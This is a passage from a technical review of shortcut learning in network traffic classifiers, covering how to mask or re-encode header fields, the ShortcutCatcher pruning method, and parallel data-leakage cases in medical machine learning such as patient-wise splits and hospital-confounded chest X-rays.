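A mask can also be a remedy if researchers keep it in place during training, testing and live use. A masking experiment only has to destroy a field's values, but a remedy should remove what identifies the flow or machine and keep whatever describes behaviour.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What can still act as an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the field | Nothing from that field | Other fields with the same information |
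| Draw one random value per flow | Which packets share a value | The new value, under a per-packet split |
| Add one random offset per flow | Distances between packets | The new starting value, under a per-packet split |
| Replace values with differences | Bytes sent and time between packets | A difference between two machines' counters |
| Add training copies with new random values | The whole flow apart from those values | The original values, if they stay in the training data |

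### Dropping a field

Dropping works best for fields that contain no information about the application. Zhao and colleagues removed the entire encrypted payload from Pcap-Encoder's input, and its macro-F1 on the 120 websites went from 63.7% to 63.6%, with a per-flow split and a frozen encoder. Removing the IP addresses instead cut the score to 13.0%. The 63.7% therefore applies only where the websites keep the addresses they had in the training data, so the large loss is no reason to put the addresses back.

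Researchers disagree about dropping fields during pre-training, when a model usually learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Huang and Yang (2026), in *Where Do Flow Semantics Reside?*, argue that random fields such as the IP ID are bad targets because no model can predict them and trying to do so adds noise to training. Their model drops the random fields and the IP addresses, leaving 41 fields for each of a flow's first ten packets. Zhao and colleagues object to removing any header information at this stage and would hide fields only when training the classifier. The two positions partly reflect different pre-training tasks. Zhao and colleagues' model, Pcap-Encoder, learned to answer questions such as whether a packet's IP checksum is correct, which requires the checksum. They did randomise addresses and the time to live during pre-training, so that the model would not memorise constant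 values.

Dropping data can also remove useful information. *Less is More* (2025) objects to including the IP ID, the IP checksum and sequence numbers without justification, but also to cutting or padding payloads to a fixed length, which can hide the packet's size. Anyone who drops the payload bytes should therefore keep the byte count as a separate feature.

### Drawing new random values

Randomising fields can preserve the structure of a conversation. *Bias in the Shadows* describes drawing random addresses and ports for a flow's first packet and applying the same replacements to the later packets, so a model can still identify which packets came from the same machine.

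The preserved structure does not always make up for the noise. In that study, random addresses and ports gave lower accuracy than zeros on four of the six datasets, for both NetMamba and the decision tree. On ISCX-VPN, NetMamba was 83.1% accurate with zeros and 78.2% with random values. If the addresses are useful only for showing who sent each packet, a single direction bit can replace them.

In *TrafficFormer*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues create additional training examples by randomising header fields. Many of these fields start from a random number, so the same flow with a different starting number would be equally valid and have the same label. Zhao and colleagues list addresses, ports and timestamps among the fields that TrafficFormer randomises. A model trained on several such copies gains less from memorising any one value. Zhou and colleagues report F1 scores up to 10% higher than earlier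 models', but this figure measures the effect of the whole system, including its new pre-training task.

Adding copies of training packets with new session numbers does not fix a per-packet split if the original numbers stay in the training data. Suppose researchers add nine such copies of every training packet to the lookup table from the earlier thought experiment. The table still contains the original numbers, so it matches the test packets and scores close to 100%. If the researchers replace the original numbers too, accuracy falls to 10%. Leftover original values may be one reason TrafficFormer still scored much higher under a per-packet split than under a per-flow split.

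### Converting a flow to relative values

Encoding a sequence number or timestamp as the difference between packets can remove its random starting value while keeping the part that reflects behaviour. In the following invented flow, a client sends a 500-byte request and a server answers with two packets. TSval is the sender's TCP timestamp, and both machines' timestamp clocks tick once per millisecond.

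| Packet | Sender | Payload (bytes) | Captured at (ms) | Sequence number | Acknowledgement number | TSval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | 500 | 0 | 731,200,001 | 2,904,500,001 | 86,400,000 |
| 2 | Server | 1,400 | 40 | 2,904,500,001 | 731,200,501 | 5,120,040 |
| 3 | Server | 600 | 48 | 2,904,501,401 | 731,200,501 | 5,120,045 |
| 4 | Client | 0 | 49 | 731,200,501 | 2,904,502,001 | 86,400,049 |

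A sequence number is converted by subtracting the first one that the same machine used, an acknowledgement number by subtracting the other machine's first sequence number, and a timestamp by subtracting the same sender's previous timestamp.

| Packet | Bytes this sender had already sent | Bytes acknowledged | Sender's clock since its last packet (ms) | Time since the previous capture (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
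| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 500 | – | 40 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 500 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 49 | 1 |

The second table would be the same whatever numbers the two machines had started from. The payload lengths can still be worked out from it, because each sender's byte count rises by the length of its previous packet. The server's count goes from 0 to 1,400 between packets 2 and 3, which is the length of packet 2. Retransmissions break this rule by taking the count back to an earlier value. The subtraction has to allow for wrap-around, since a sequence number returns to zero after about 4.29 billion.

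Relative sequence numbers have to be calculated separately for each direction of a flow. *Bias in the Shadows* describes its relative values as differences between adjacent packets, and its flows contain both directions. Subtracting packet 1's sequence number from packet 2's gives 2,173,300,000, the difference between the two machines' random starting values. Subtracting packet 3's from packet 4's gives −2,173,300,900, almost the same number with the opposite sign. A classifier could use either one to recognise the flow.

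Timestamp differences need similar care because, as Huang and Yang point out, TCP timestamps follow the senders' clocks, not packet arrival times. In the example, the server sent its two packets 5 milliseconds apart, but they arrived 8 milliseconds apart because the second took longer to cross the network. The 5-millisecond gap is closer to what the application did. However, timestamp clocks tick at different rates on different systems, so the same pause can produce different numbers, and the rate may reveal the type of machine. Capture times avoid that problem and also exist for UDP packets, but they include network delays.

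Relative values have not clearly improved accuracy. *Bias in the Shadows* tested two models on six datasets, with separate tests for timestamps and for sequence and acknowledgement numbers. Relative values did better than zeros in only 9 of the 24 comparisons. One likely reason is that the IP header already contains each packet's length, so the sequence numbers add little. Each test drew its training and test flows from the same dataset, so the results could not show whether relative values help a classifier on a new network.

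### Updating the fields that depend on a change

After a field is changed, other fields can still contain its old value. TCP acknowledgement numbers repeat the other machine's sequence numbers, so a flow needs two random offsets. One applies to the client's sequence numbers and the server's acknowledgements, and the other to the server's sequence numbers and the client's acknowledgements. Selective acknowledgements, a TCP option that lists which later bytes have arrived, also contain sequence numbers and need the same offsets. The echoed timestamp, TSecr, must change with the TSval it repeats.

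Deleting an option can also leave traces. The TCP timestamp option usually adds 12 bytes to the header, including padding. If a researcher removes the option but doesn't update the header-length field, that field still shows that the sender used it.

Researchers should handle checksums after changing the other fields, because checksums depend on almost all of them. The old checksum can reveal part of the original addresses, so it has to be recalculated or dropped. Recalculating a TCP checksum requires the complete packet, so researchers have to do it before shortening the payload. The new checksum depends on the replacement addresses, which is harmless if those are random and the train-test split keeps each flow on one side. If the classifier doesn't need valid packets as input, dropping both the IP and TCP checksums is simpler.

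### ShortcutCatcher's pruning loop

All of these remedies require someone to decide which fields to change. ShortcutCatcher, the program developed by Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, makes that choice by testing fields on data from a different setting. It needs a large training set and a much smaller verification set, recorded at another time or on another network and labelled with the same classes. It works as follows:

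1. Train a classifier on the training set with all features.
2. Rank the features by how much the classifier relies on them.
3. Remove each of the top five in turn, retrain without it, and measure accuracy on the verification set. Put the feature back before trying the next one.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose absence gave the highest verification accuracy, even if accuracy fell.
5. Retrain without that feature, and save the new classifier if its verification accuracy is the best so far.
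6. Go back to step 2. When no features remain, return the saved classifier.

A third dataset, the check set, plays no part in the loop and provides the final score.

For flows, the researchers used headers from the first five packets. They treated most fields as a separate feature in each packet, and each byte of an IP address as its own feature. On App-Time, the dataset of 27 Android applications, a complete run with a random forest took 86 rounds and about two and a half hours. Testing every combination of 86 features would require training about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> classifiers. The early rounds usually remove the most harmful features, so a shorter run may be enough.

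Recursive feature elimination, an older method, also retrains a classifier repeatedly and removes features as it goes. But it removes the features the classifier relies on least, to keep or improve accuracy on data like the training set. In the earlier example with one laptop per class, recursive elimination would keep the laptop's address to the end. ShortcutCatcher would test the address in its first round, and the classifier would do better without it on a verification set from other laptops.

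With only one candidate in step 3, the program has to remove the most important feature every time, even if that feature is useful on the new network. On App-Time, macro-F1 in the simulated deployment stayed at 17.3% with one candidate. It rose to 30.9% with three, 26.5% with five and 25.6% with seven. Testing more candidates should make it easier to find the best removal, but it also raises the chance of picking one that helps the verification set by luck.

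### Scores before and after pruning

The table below gives the random forest's macro-F1. The middle column of scores is for the unpruned classifier on the check set, and the last is for the pruned one.

| Dataset | What changed after training | Test data from the training period | Deployment, before pruning | Deployment, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN, 6 services | Time | 88.0% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
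| App-Time, 27 applications | Time and network | 66.5% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| TLS-120, 120 websites | Time and network | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |
| TLS-120, 120 websites | Time | 61.4% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

On the VPN data, pruning quadrupled the deployment score, but only to half of the 88.0% in the original test, which used a random split of flows within the training period. When Zhao, Boffa and colleagues used a time-ordered split instead, the test score was 53.9%, so much of the apparent loss in deployment arose because the random split had inflated the original score. The dataset is also small, with 240 flows in the check set, so a score near 40% has a sampling error of about 3 points.

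The two rows for TLS-120 show how much the result depends on the verification set. When only time had passed, the websites' addresses were still useful and pruning did not improve the classifier. When the addresses changed as well, the score fell to 9.5%, and pruning roughly doubled it. ShortcutCatcher therefore finds features that fail in one particular setting, so whether a field should be removed depends on where the classifier will be used.

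Pruning did not help every model. When both the time and the network changed, a small neural network scored 21.2% on the VPN data before pruning and 21.1% after it. On the 120 websites, the same type of model improved from 2.6% to 15.8%.

### What the loop can miss

The later recordings were real, but the researchers simulated the change of network by altering addresses, timestamps and checksums. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, because the verification set penalises the fields they already suspected. In the run on the VPN data with both changes, the first 13 features removed were all address bytes or TCP timestamps. But the loop also exposed the checksum-offloading fault in App-Time, which nobody had been looking for.

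This test could be harsher than a real change of network because every replacement address began with 128.66, whereas a website may keep its real address when a visitor connects from somewhere else. It could also be milder, because the forged packets kept their original time to live, window sizes and lengths, all of which can change on another network. A classifier that relies on the time to live could therefore pass this test but fail in use.

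Removing one feature at a time can miss redundant identifiers, such as a session number and a client port, because the verification score may not change until both are gone. The program may still remove both, because it removes a feature in every round and may reach the second identifier later. But when several removals look equally good, chance differences can lead it to discard a useful feature, which it never restores. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues suggest removing groups of features together.

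The loop can also overfit to the verification set, since it compares hundreds of classifiers on the same few examples. To see how many examples it needs, the researchers drew five random samples of each size from the verification set of App-Ver, a dataset with old and new versions of 25 applications. With both time and network changed, the unpruned classifier scored 16.6%. Pruned classifiers averaged 31.2% (± 6.6 points) with 100 verification flows, or four per application, and 28.6% (± 2.3 points) with 200. A few examples per class can be enough, but the result then depends heavily on which ones the researchers label.

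### Varying the data instead

Pruning identifiers cannot stop behavioural features, such as packet lengths, from changing with the network. *Rosetta* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2023) recorded about 1.8 million flows to 12 websites from six network environments: wired connections in China, South Korea and the United States, and Wi-Fi, 4G and 3G in China. It trained six neural networks on the wired Chinese traffic, using only the sequence of packet lengths, so there were no addresses, ports or session numbers to prune. Average accuracy was 86.0% on wired Chinese traffic and between 66.9% and 77.4% in the other five environments.

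The lengths changed because TCP adapts to the network. Lost packets led to repeated or reordered lengths, and delays led the sender to combine small pieces of data. In one flow, packets of 51, 163 and 380 bytes became a single packet of 514 bytes, which is their total of 594 minus two 40-byte headers.

Rosetta simulates these effects. Xie and colleagues made about 120 variants of each flow in a separate dataset, varying the packet loss rate, delay and maximum packet size. They then trained a neural network to produce similar outputs for variants of the same flow, and fed those outputs to ordinary classifiers.

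To test this, Xie and colleagues took the payloads and timing from an existing dataset of harmless and malicious traffic and resent them over real connections. For classifiers trained on a local network, average accuracy on traffic sent from the United States to China rose from 57.2% to 83.9%. On a wired connection within China, where the original classifiers already did well, it fell from 94.1% to 91.6%. They attribute such losses to removing features that help only on networks similar to the training network.

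Simulation covers only the changes its designers thought of. Rosetta models TCP, so it would not reproduce a new version of an application or a fault in the recording software. Sending old payloads over a new connection produces real headers and delays, but the application cannot respond to them, for example by lowering video quality on a slow link. New recordings cover all of these changes but take more work. Researchers should record every class on several machines, networks and days, because a new network that supplies only one class creates another collection artefact.

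Varied recordings also help with pruning, because even a small recording from another network can serve as a verification set. With only ten flows for each of 25 applications, ShortcutCatcher raised the score on App-Ver from 16.6% to 28.5%.

### A working procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a bad split or a faulty recording can make every later measurement misleading.

1. **Describe the intended use.** Write down which networks, machines and period the classifier has to cover, and which fields will be available there.
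2. **Choose the split to match.** Keep each flow on one side at the very least. Hold out machines, servers, recordings or dates if the classifier will have to handle new ones.
3. **Set aside two small labelled recordings from another setting.** Use one to choose features and leave the other untouched until the end. If new recordings are impossible, alter a copy of later data and note which fields the alteration leaves unchanged.
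4. **Inspect the recordings.** Look for missing Ethernet headers, repeated TCP checksums, and classes that occupy separate hours or machines. Record the traffic again where a fault affects whole classes.
5. **List what each field identifies.** Include fields calculated from other fields, and measure how well each one predicts the class, the flow and the machine.
6. **Remove or re-encode the identifiers that will not carry over.** Convert sequence numbers and timestamps separately for each direction, keep packet lengths and gaps, and update or drop the checksums last.
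7. **Retrain on the altered data.** Apply exactly the same code to the training data, the test data and live traffic.
8. **Check for identifiers that remain.** Shuffle the labels among whole flows or machines. If the score stays high, return to step 5.
9. **Prune what is left.** Run a loop like ShortcutCatcher's on the first outside recording, and remove fields with the same information as a group.
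10. **Test once on the second outside recording.** Report the score before and after pruning, next to that of a simple model that uses only packet sizes, directions and gaps.

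## Hard cases between identity and behaviour

Some identifiers are useful features, and some behavioural features work only on the network that supplied the training data. Sorting fields into identifiers and behaviour is therefore not enough to decide which ones a classifier should receive.

### A criterion for keeping a field

A field is legitimate if its link to the classes will still hold in the traffic that the classifier has to label. For a field X and a class Y, this means

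$$P_{\text{training}}(Y \mid X = x) \approx P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid X = x)$$

for the values *x* that will occur in use. Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *One Task to Rule Them All*, define a classification task in similar terms. For them, a task is a question about the joint distribution of inputs and labels in real traffic, and a dataset is a sample that may or may not represent that distribution.

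Random session numbers fail the criterion because their values recur only by coincidence. A laptop's address fails if the laptop ran only one application during the recording but runs many once the classifier is deployed. Other fields can pass on one network and fail on another, so applying the criterion requires knowing where the classifier will run and for how long.

### Server addresses

Zhao and colleagues tested several models on single packets with and without IP addresses, using a per-flow split. XGBoost and LightGBM are both ensembles of decision trees. The scores are macro-F1:

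| Model | 120 websites, with addresses | Without | 16 applications, with addresses | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0% | 39.4% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| XGBoost | 82.0% | 41.3% | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| LightGBM | 82.4% | 40.6% | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| Small neural network | 68.8% | 30.5% | 65.1% | 52.5% |
| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7% | 13.0% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The higher scores are not necessarily inflated. If people on a network keep visiting the same websites and those websites keep their servers, the addresses will be as informative next month as they were in the test. ShortcutCatcher's results on the 120 websites support this, because the score hardly changed when only time had passed.

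An address can be worth keeping as a feature even if some servers move. Suppose a classifier with addresses is 78% accurate when the addresses are unchanged and 10% accurate when they have changed, while a classifier without them is always 39% accurate. The first is more accurate overall if more than about 43% of the traffic involves unchanged addresses.

However, the table does not isolate the value of server addresses, because the researchers removed both addresses at once and either field in a two-way flow can hold the client's address. A client's address is a legitimate clue to a website only if the same person keeps visiting the same sites from that machine. Researchers could separate the two effects by sorting the addresses into client and server before training, then removing one at a time.

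An operator can also use addresses outside the classifier. In Akbari and colleagues' scenario, addresses or other clues have already narrowed the possible services to 25, and the classifier uses packet sizes, directions and timing to choose among them. When a server moves, staff can correct an address list without retraining the classifier.

### Server ports and server names

A server port is a legitimate feature when an application keeps using it. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* examined the ports of 15 applications in ISCX-VPN. Many applications shared some destination ports, while other ports belonged almost exclusively to one application. These application-specific ports may remain useful on another network.

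The paper found that, on average, 87% of an application's port and protocol combinations were unique to it. This does not establish that applications use different server ports, because the combinations include the client's temporary port. The file-copying protocols SCP and SFTP both normally use server port 22, yet 96% of SCP's combinations and 91% of SFTP's appeared in no other application.

Background traffic adds to the problem. One of the two most common destination ports was 5355, which computers use to look up names on the local network, whatever application a researcher is recording. A lookup from a new client port still counts as a combination unique to that application. A fairer test would use only the server's port, leave out background traffic and check the result on a later recording.

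When the server name in the TLS handshake also supplied the label, a model that reads the name only has to reproduce the labelling rule. It may score 100%, and the rule may hold for every future flow with a visible name, but a text search would work as well. The classifier is needed for flows where encryption hides the name or, as Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out, a resumed session lacks the handshake. Its training data can still be labelled by server name if recorded where the name is available, but the classifier cannot use the name as a feature.

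The name is more useful when the label comes from another source, such as a record of which application was running. *Bias in the Shadows* describes it as a potentially valid signal for recognising applications but a fragile one for malware, which can change its behaviour to evade detection.

The same paper reports that removing the server name consistently lowered accuracy, but its detailed results don't support this. Setting the name to zero raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of six datasets, and the largest loss was 1.8 points. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, accuracy fell by 0.3 points even though the public files contain no server names, so differences of that size are probably noise. The results also don't show that names are uninformative, because two of the other datasets, ISCX-VPN and USTC-TFC, contain little encrypted traffic and therefore few names to remove.

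### Time to live and window size

Time to live and window size reveal little about which website someone is visiting, but operating systems set the starting values of both. According to *Application of Tabular Transformer Architectures for Operating System Fingerprinting* (2025), a packet with a time to live of 128 and a window size of 8,192 probably comes from Windows 10. The two fields alone usually identify only a broad group of systems.

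In CIC-IDS-2017, the time to live is a legitimate feature for recognising operating systems but a collection artefact when the task is detecting attacks. *New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (2020) used the dataset to recognise operating systems, using nPrintML's bit-by-bit representation of packets. The time to live was the most important field in the IP header, followed by the IP ID. Jacobs and colleagues examined an nPrintML model that detected attacks in the same dataset and found that it also relied on the time to live, but there the field mostly reflected where the attackers' machines were.

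Even when the task is to identify operating systems, a legitimate field can mislead a model because of how the data was collected. Only 13 machines in the dataset had usable traffic, so a model could learn to recognise individual machines instead of their systems. A host-disjoint split would test this if each system runs on several machines. The time to live falls at every router, so a model trained on traffic recorded beside the machines may fail on traffic recorded farther away unless researchers round the value up to a common starting value, such as 64 or 128.

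*OS Fingerprinting* (Anderson and McGrew, 2017) shows how much more a classifier can learn from several protocols than from one. The study combined TCP/IP fields with data from TLS and HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, and used several sessions from each machine. On a real private network, the classifier identified the operating system's major version with 99.4% accuracy and its minor version with 97.5%. Attempts to disguise a system often failed because the signs are hard to alter in every protocol, especially TLS.

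For attack detection, better recordings can remove the artefact. In *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), four models separated harmless from malicious flows almost entirely by time to live, because nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic had the same value. When the researchers changed the recording set-up, the models relied on the initial window size instead. After another change, the researchers found no obvious shortcuts. If they had only deleted the time to live from the original data, the second artefact would have remained.

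### When packet sizes work like a lookup table

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training flows and gives each new flow the label of the most similar one. *Lightweight Traffic Classification* (Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek, 2025) describes each flow with 30 numbers: the size, direction and preceding time gap of each of its first ten packets. The distance between two flows is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, with each millisecond counting a tenth as much as a byte. If two flows differ only by 40 bytes in one packet and 100 milliseconds in one gap, their distance is 40 + 10 = 50.

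They compared this method with published results, mostly from deep-learning models, on nine tasks from eight datasets. It came within 0.4 points of the published accuracy on four tasks and beat it on two. It was 2.2 points behind on USTC-TFC and more than 7 points behind on two ISCX-VPN tasks, where the published model also used payloads. These comparisons depend on which published model is chosen. On CIC-IDS-2017, the method's 99.8% was 4 points above the published figure they chose, but Jerabek and colleagues cite another model that reached 99.9%.

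Pesek and colleagues then reduced the training data. The median drop in performance was under 1 point with 10% of the flows and under 3 points with 1%. They attribute the small drop to redundant flows, which a random split places in both the training and test sets. One would also expect this result from an easy task whose classes are far apart, even without duplicates.

Jerabek and colleagues found that accuracy across their datasets rose with the share of flows that had an exact duplicate in the same class (a rank correlation of 0.74). They conclude that duplicates shared between the training and test sets made the tasks trivial. But an application that always behaves the same way will both produce many duplicates and be easy to recognise, so the correlation alone does not show how much the shared duplicates inflated the scores. Researchers could find out by scoring test flows that have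 an exact copy in the training set separately from those that don't.

Copies that come from ordinary use will recur in live traffic. A script that opens one page a thousand times also produces copies, but these may not recur, because real users may not behave like the script. On a dataset of five Google services, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on scripted traffic was 98% accurate on more scripted traffic and 71% accurate on traffic from people. None of the flows from people exactly matched a training flow. The best published model's accuracy also fell, from 99% to 80%, so the missing copies are unlikely to explain the whole loss. The human test set has only 83 flows, so the 71% has a sampling error of about 5 points.

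To calculate the accuracy ceiling mentioned earlier, Jerabek and colleagues assumed that a perfect classifier gives identical flows with conflicting labels the most common one:

$$\text{maximum accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{unique}} + N_{\text{same}} + \sum_i M_i}{N}$$

Here N is the number of flows, N<sub>unique</sub> is the number without a duplicate, and N<sub>same</sub> is the number whose duplicates all have the same label as they do. M<sub>i</sub> is the number of flows with the most common label in mixed group *i*. Suppose four of ten flows are unique, three are identical mail flows, and the other three are identical to each other but two are labelled "chat" and one "video". The maximum is then (4 + 3 + 2)/10, or 90%. For UTMobileNet21, a dataset of mobile applications, the maximum is 93.5%.

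In CIC-IDS-2017, 52% of malicious flows are identical to at least one harmless flow. A detector that flagged every such match would raise a false alarm on 9.1% of harmless flows. Jerabek and colleagues call this the minimum false-alarm rate, but it applies only to a detector that must catch every attack. They suggest looking at several consecutive flows, grouped by protocol or address. The address would then identify which flows to group but would not be a feature, so the classifier would see only how the grouped flows behaved.

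### The same services on another network

Packet sizes and timing can also fail the criterion when a classifier moves to another network. Akbari and colleagues compared traffic to 25 services on two large networks: one run by CESNET, the Czech research network, and one from the telecoms company Orange in another country. The models saw only the payload sizes, directions and time gaps of the first 30 packets with data, and no addresses, ports or session numbers. After training on CESNET traffic, they had these accuracies:

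| Model | CESNET, later days | Orange, June 2021 | Orange, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 93.1% | 22.4% | 23.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.0% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| Transformer | 90.9% | 30.2% | 27.7% |

Changes over time cannot explain most of this loss. The CESNET recordings also date from October 2021, and accuracy on them barely fell between the validation data and the test data from the last three days. The best transformer with different input scaling still reached only 35% on Orange's October traffic.

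The researchers matched the labels and features of the two datasets, but small differences in recording may remain, and the services were not equally common on the Orange network. Even so, losses of 60 to 70 points show that the link between packet sequences and services can hold for days on one network and mostly fail on another. Packet sequences would therefore be legitimate features for a classifier used only at CESNET, but a poor choice for one sold to other operators.

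### Three positions on excluding fields

Wickramasinghe and colleagues recommend excluding addresses, ports, server names and session-specific fields as a rule. Devices randomise their hardware addresses and networks reassign IP addresses, so a model that relies on them can fail even when the applications have not changed. The researchers also observed that strong identifiers can stop a model from learning from other fields, so an address could weaken the model even while it is still valid.

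A fixed rule's mistakes are also easy to see, because wrongly removing a useful field lowers the test score, whereas wrongly keeping a shortcut raises it and causes a failure later. But the rule can remove information that a task needs. For example, it discourages relying on window size, which helps to identify an operating system.

*Bias in the Shadows* argues that whether to exclude identifiers such as addresses should depend on the dataset and deployment. The paper would allow them in controlled industrial networks or other static ones, after a check of how closely they depend on the environment, whether they would transfer and whether they helped to create the labels. For example, hiding addresses gains little in a factory whose machines have kept the same ones for ten years. The paper also scrutinises behavioural features, warning that rules based on packet length can become obsolete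 just as fixed address mappings can.

This position fits the evidence from Orange and CESNET well, but it requires knowledge that a dataset alone cannot provide. The paper's masking experiments cannot provide it either, because each used training and test flows from the same dataset.

Zhao and colleagues treat hiding a field as part of defining the task. A classifier has to generalise across networks if addresses are hidden, but becomes "a more dedicated model" if it can use them. On this view, the random forest's scores are both valid, with 78.0% for recognising websites at familiar addresses and 39.4% for recognising them without addresses. Readers can use whichever score matches their situation without deciding whether addresses are legitimate features in general.

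The weakness is that almost any benchmark can be described as a task. For example, someone could defend a per-packet split by saying the task is to label the remaining packets of partly labelled connections. Zhao and colleagues reject that split because a deployed classifier could not use the links between training and test packets from the same connection, so they too need a criterion based on real use.

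The three positions treat random session numbers differently, but all are meant to stop a classifier from succeeding by memorising connections. Wickramasinghe and colleagues mask the numbers, *Bias in the Shadows* converts them to relative values, and Zhao and colleagues use a per-flow split. The positions disagree mainly about fields such as server addresses when nobody knows where the classifier will run, as is usual for a public benchmark. The first assumes an unfamiliar network, the second requires more information before deciding, and the third allows either choice if the task description states it.

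For a public benchmark, the third position is the most informative if researchers publish scores with and without addresses and use a split that matches each task. Even the score without addresses does not reliably predict performance on a new network, because packet sizes and timing may change there too. An operator who knows the network can follow the second position and test the classifier with and without addresses on recent traffic from that network.

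## The same fault in medicine, brain recordings and other data

A classifier can recognise a patient, a hospital or a moment in a recording session just as it can recognise a connection. Medical datasets often contain many measurements from each of a few people, as a traffic recording contains many packets from each flow. Researchers also combine data from hospitals where a disease is common with data from hospitals where it is rare, which links the source to the diagnosis. The main cases have close counterparts in network traffic:

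| Data | What the classifier can recognise | Network counterpart | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings used for diagnosis | The patient | A session number shared by a flow's packets | Keeping each patient on one side of the split |
| Breast scans with patient numbers | Where or when the data originated | Ports assigned in order | Data from a new source |
| Chest X-rays | The hospital or scanner | A machine's address | Data from another hospital |
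| Brain recordings made while people view pictures | The time within the session | A timestamp clock | Showing the classes in random order |

### Patients in place of flows

A phone or wearable sensor can produce hundreds of readings per person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of splitting them into training and test sets. A record-wise split assigns readings at random, like a per-packet split. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's readings in the same set, like a per-flow split.

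In their example, two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that slow walkers are ill gets only two of the four right. But if each person supplies ten readings and the split is record-wise, a classifier can score 100% by memorising the four people's speeds, learning for instance that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill.

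Saeb and colleagues then simulated readings, which allowed them to calculate the true error. Each value was the sum of four parts:

$$\text{value} = \text{disease effect} + \text{personal trait} + \text{variation between readings} + \text{noise}$$

The disease effect has one value for patients and the opposite value for healthy people. The personal trait is a random number that stays the same in all of a person's readings, while the variation between readings is a random number that changes with each reading. The researchers varied the size of these two random parts to see how each affected the error.

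Like a session number, the personal trait identifies its source, here a person, but contains no information about the label, here the disease. With only a few people, increasing the trait's size sharply raised the error under a subject-wise split but not under a record-wise split. The classifiers' true error on ten new people was close to the subject-wise estimate and far above the record-wise one. The gap between the splits narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to tell apart. This limit applies much less to session numbers, since a 32-bit field can hold a different value for each of millions of flows.

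The researchers also used real phone recordings of 30 people who were walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. They trained a random forest to identify the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement. Its error was about 2% under a record-wise split, however many people the data included. Under a subject-wise split, its error was 27% with two people, 9% with thirty, and about 7% when it was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one.

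The 25-point gap with two people overstates the inflation because the subject-wise classifier had learned from only one person, which is the underfitting Little warned about. The remaining 5-point gap is better evidence. Its cause differs from that in the walking-speed example. Everyone performed every activity, so recognising a person did not reveal the answer, but the classifier could learn how each person walks or climbs stairs. For an app that first learns its owner's movements, the lower error might even be the relevant one.

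Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers published after 2010 that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes split their data by record. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6% in those that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person. The papers addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

### Patient numbers and X-rays that reveal the source

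Splitting by patient does not help when the classifier recognises where the data came from. The KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, provided an early example in 2008. Contestants had to find breast cancer using 117 measurements of each suspicious spot on a scan. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, and included their patient numbers. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, describe how their winning team noticed that the numbers fell into groups:

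| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Each patient has a different number, just as each session does. These patient numbers also indicated which group a new patient belonged to, while a random session number is useless for a new flow. The pattern held in the competition's test data. The team suspected that the groups came from different hospitals or equipment. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

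Adding the group to a linear classifier raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 when no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The score was the area under a curve plotting the share of cancer patients found against the false-alarm rate, over a range of rates 0.1 wide, so its maximum was 0.1. The average share of cancer patients found over that range therefore rose from about 83% to 88%.

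The numbers mattered far more in a second task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible, with a single cancer patient on the list disqualifying the entry. When Perlich and colleagues ranked the training patients without using the numbers, the first cancer patient appeared within about the first 200. With the numbers, the first one appeared after about 1,100. They submitted a list of 1,020 patients from the test data.

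Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem, because the 117 measurements also contained information about the patient's group. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to predict the group from these measurements, using only harmless spots. Its AUC was 0.865 for the lowest-numbered group and 0.75 for the highest, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the data were collected, such as machine calibration. The patients may also have differed between groups, for example in age.

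Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same fault in images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to recognise where an X-ray came from correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

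A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the NIH and Indiana images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The AUC is calculated from pairs of images, one with the disease and one without, and measures how often the network ranks the diseased image higher. The hospitals' pneumonia rates imply that nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set had a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and a pneumonia-free image from NIH. A network could rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network within one hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined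 AUC was therefore inflated, and the network did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that had supplied its training data.

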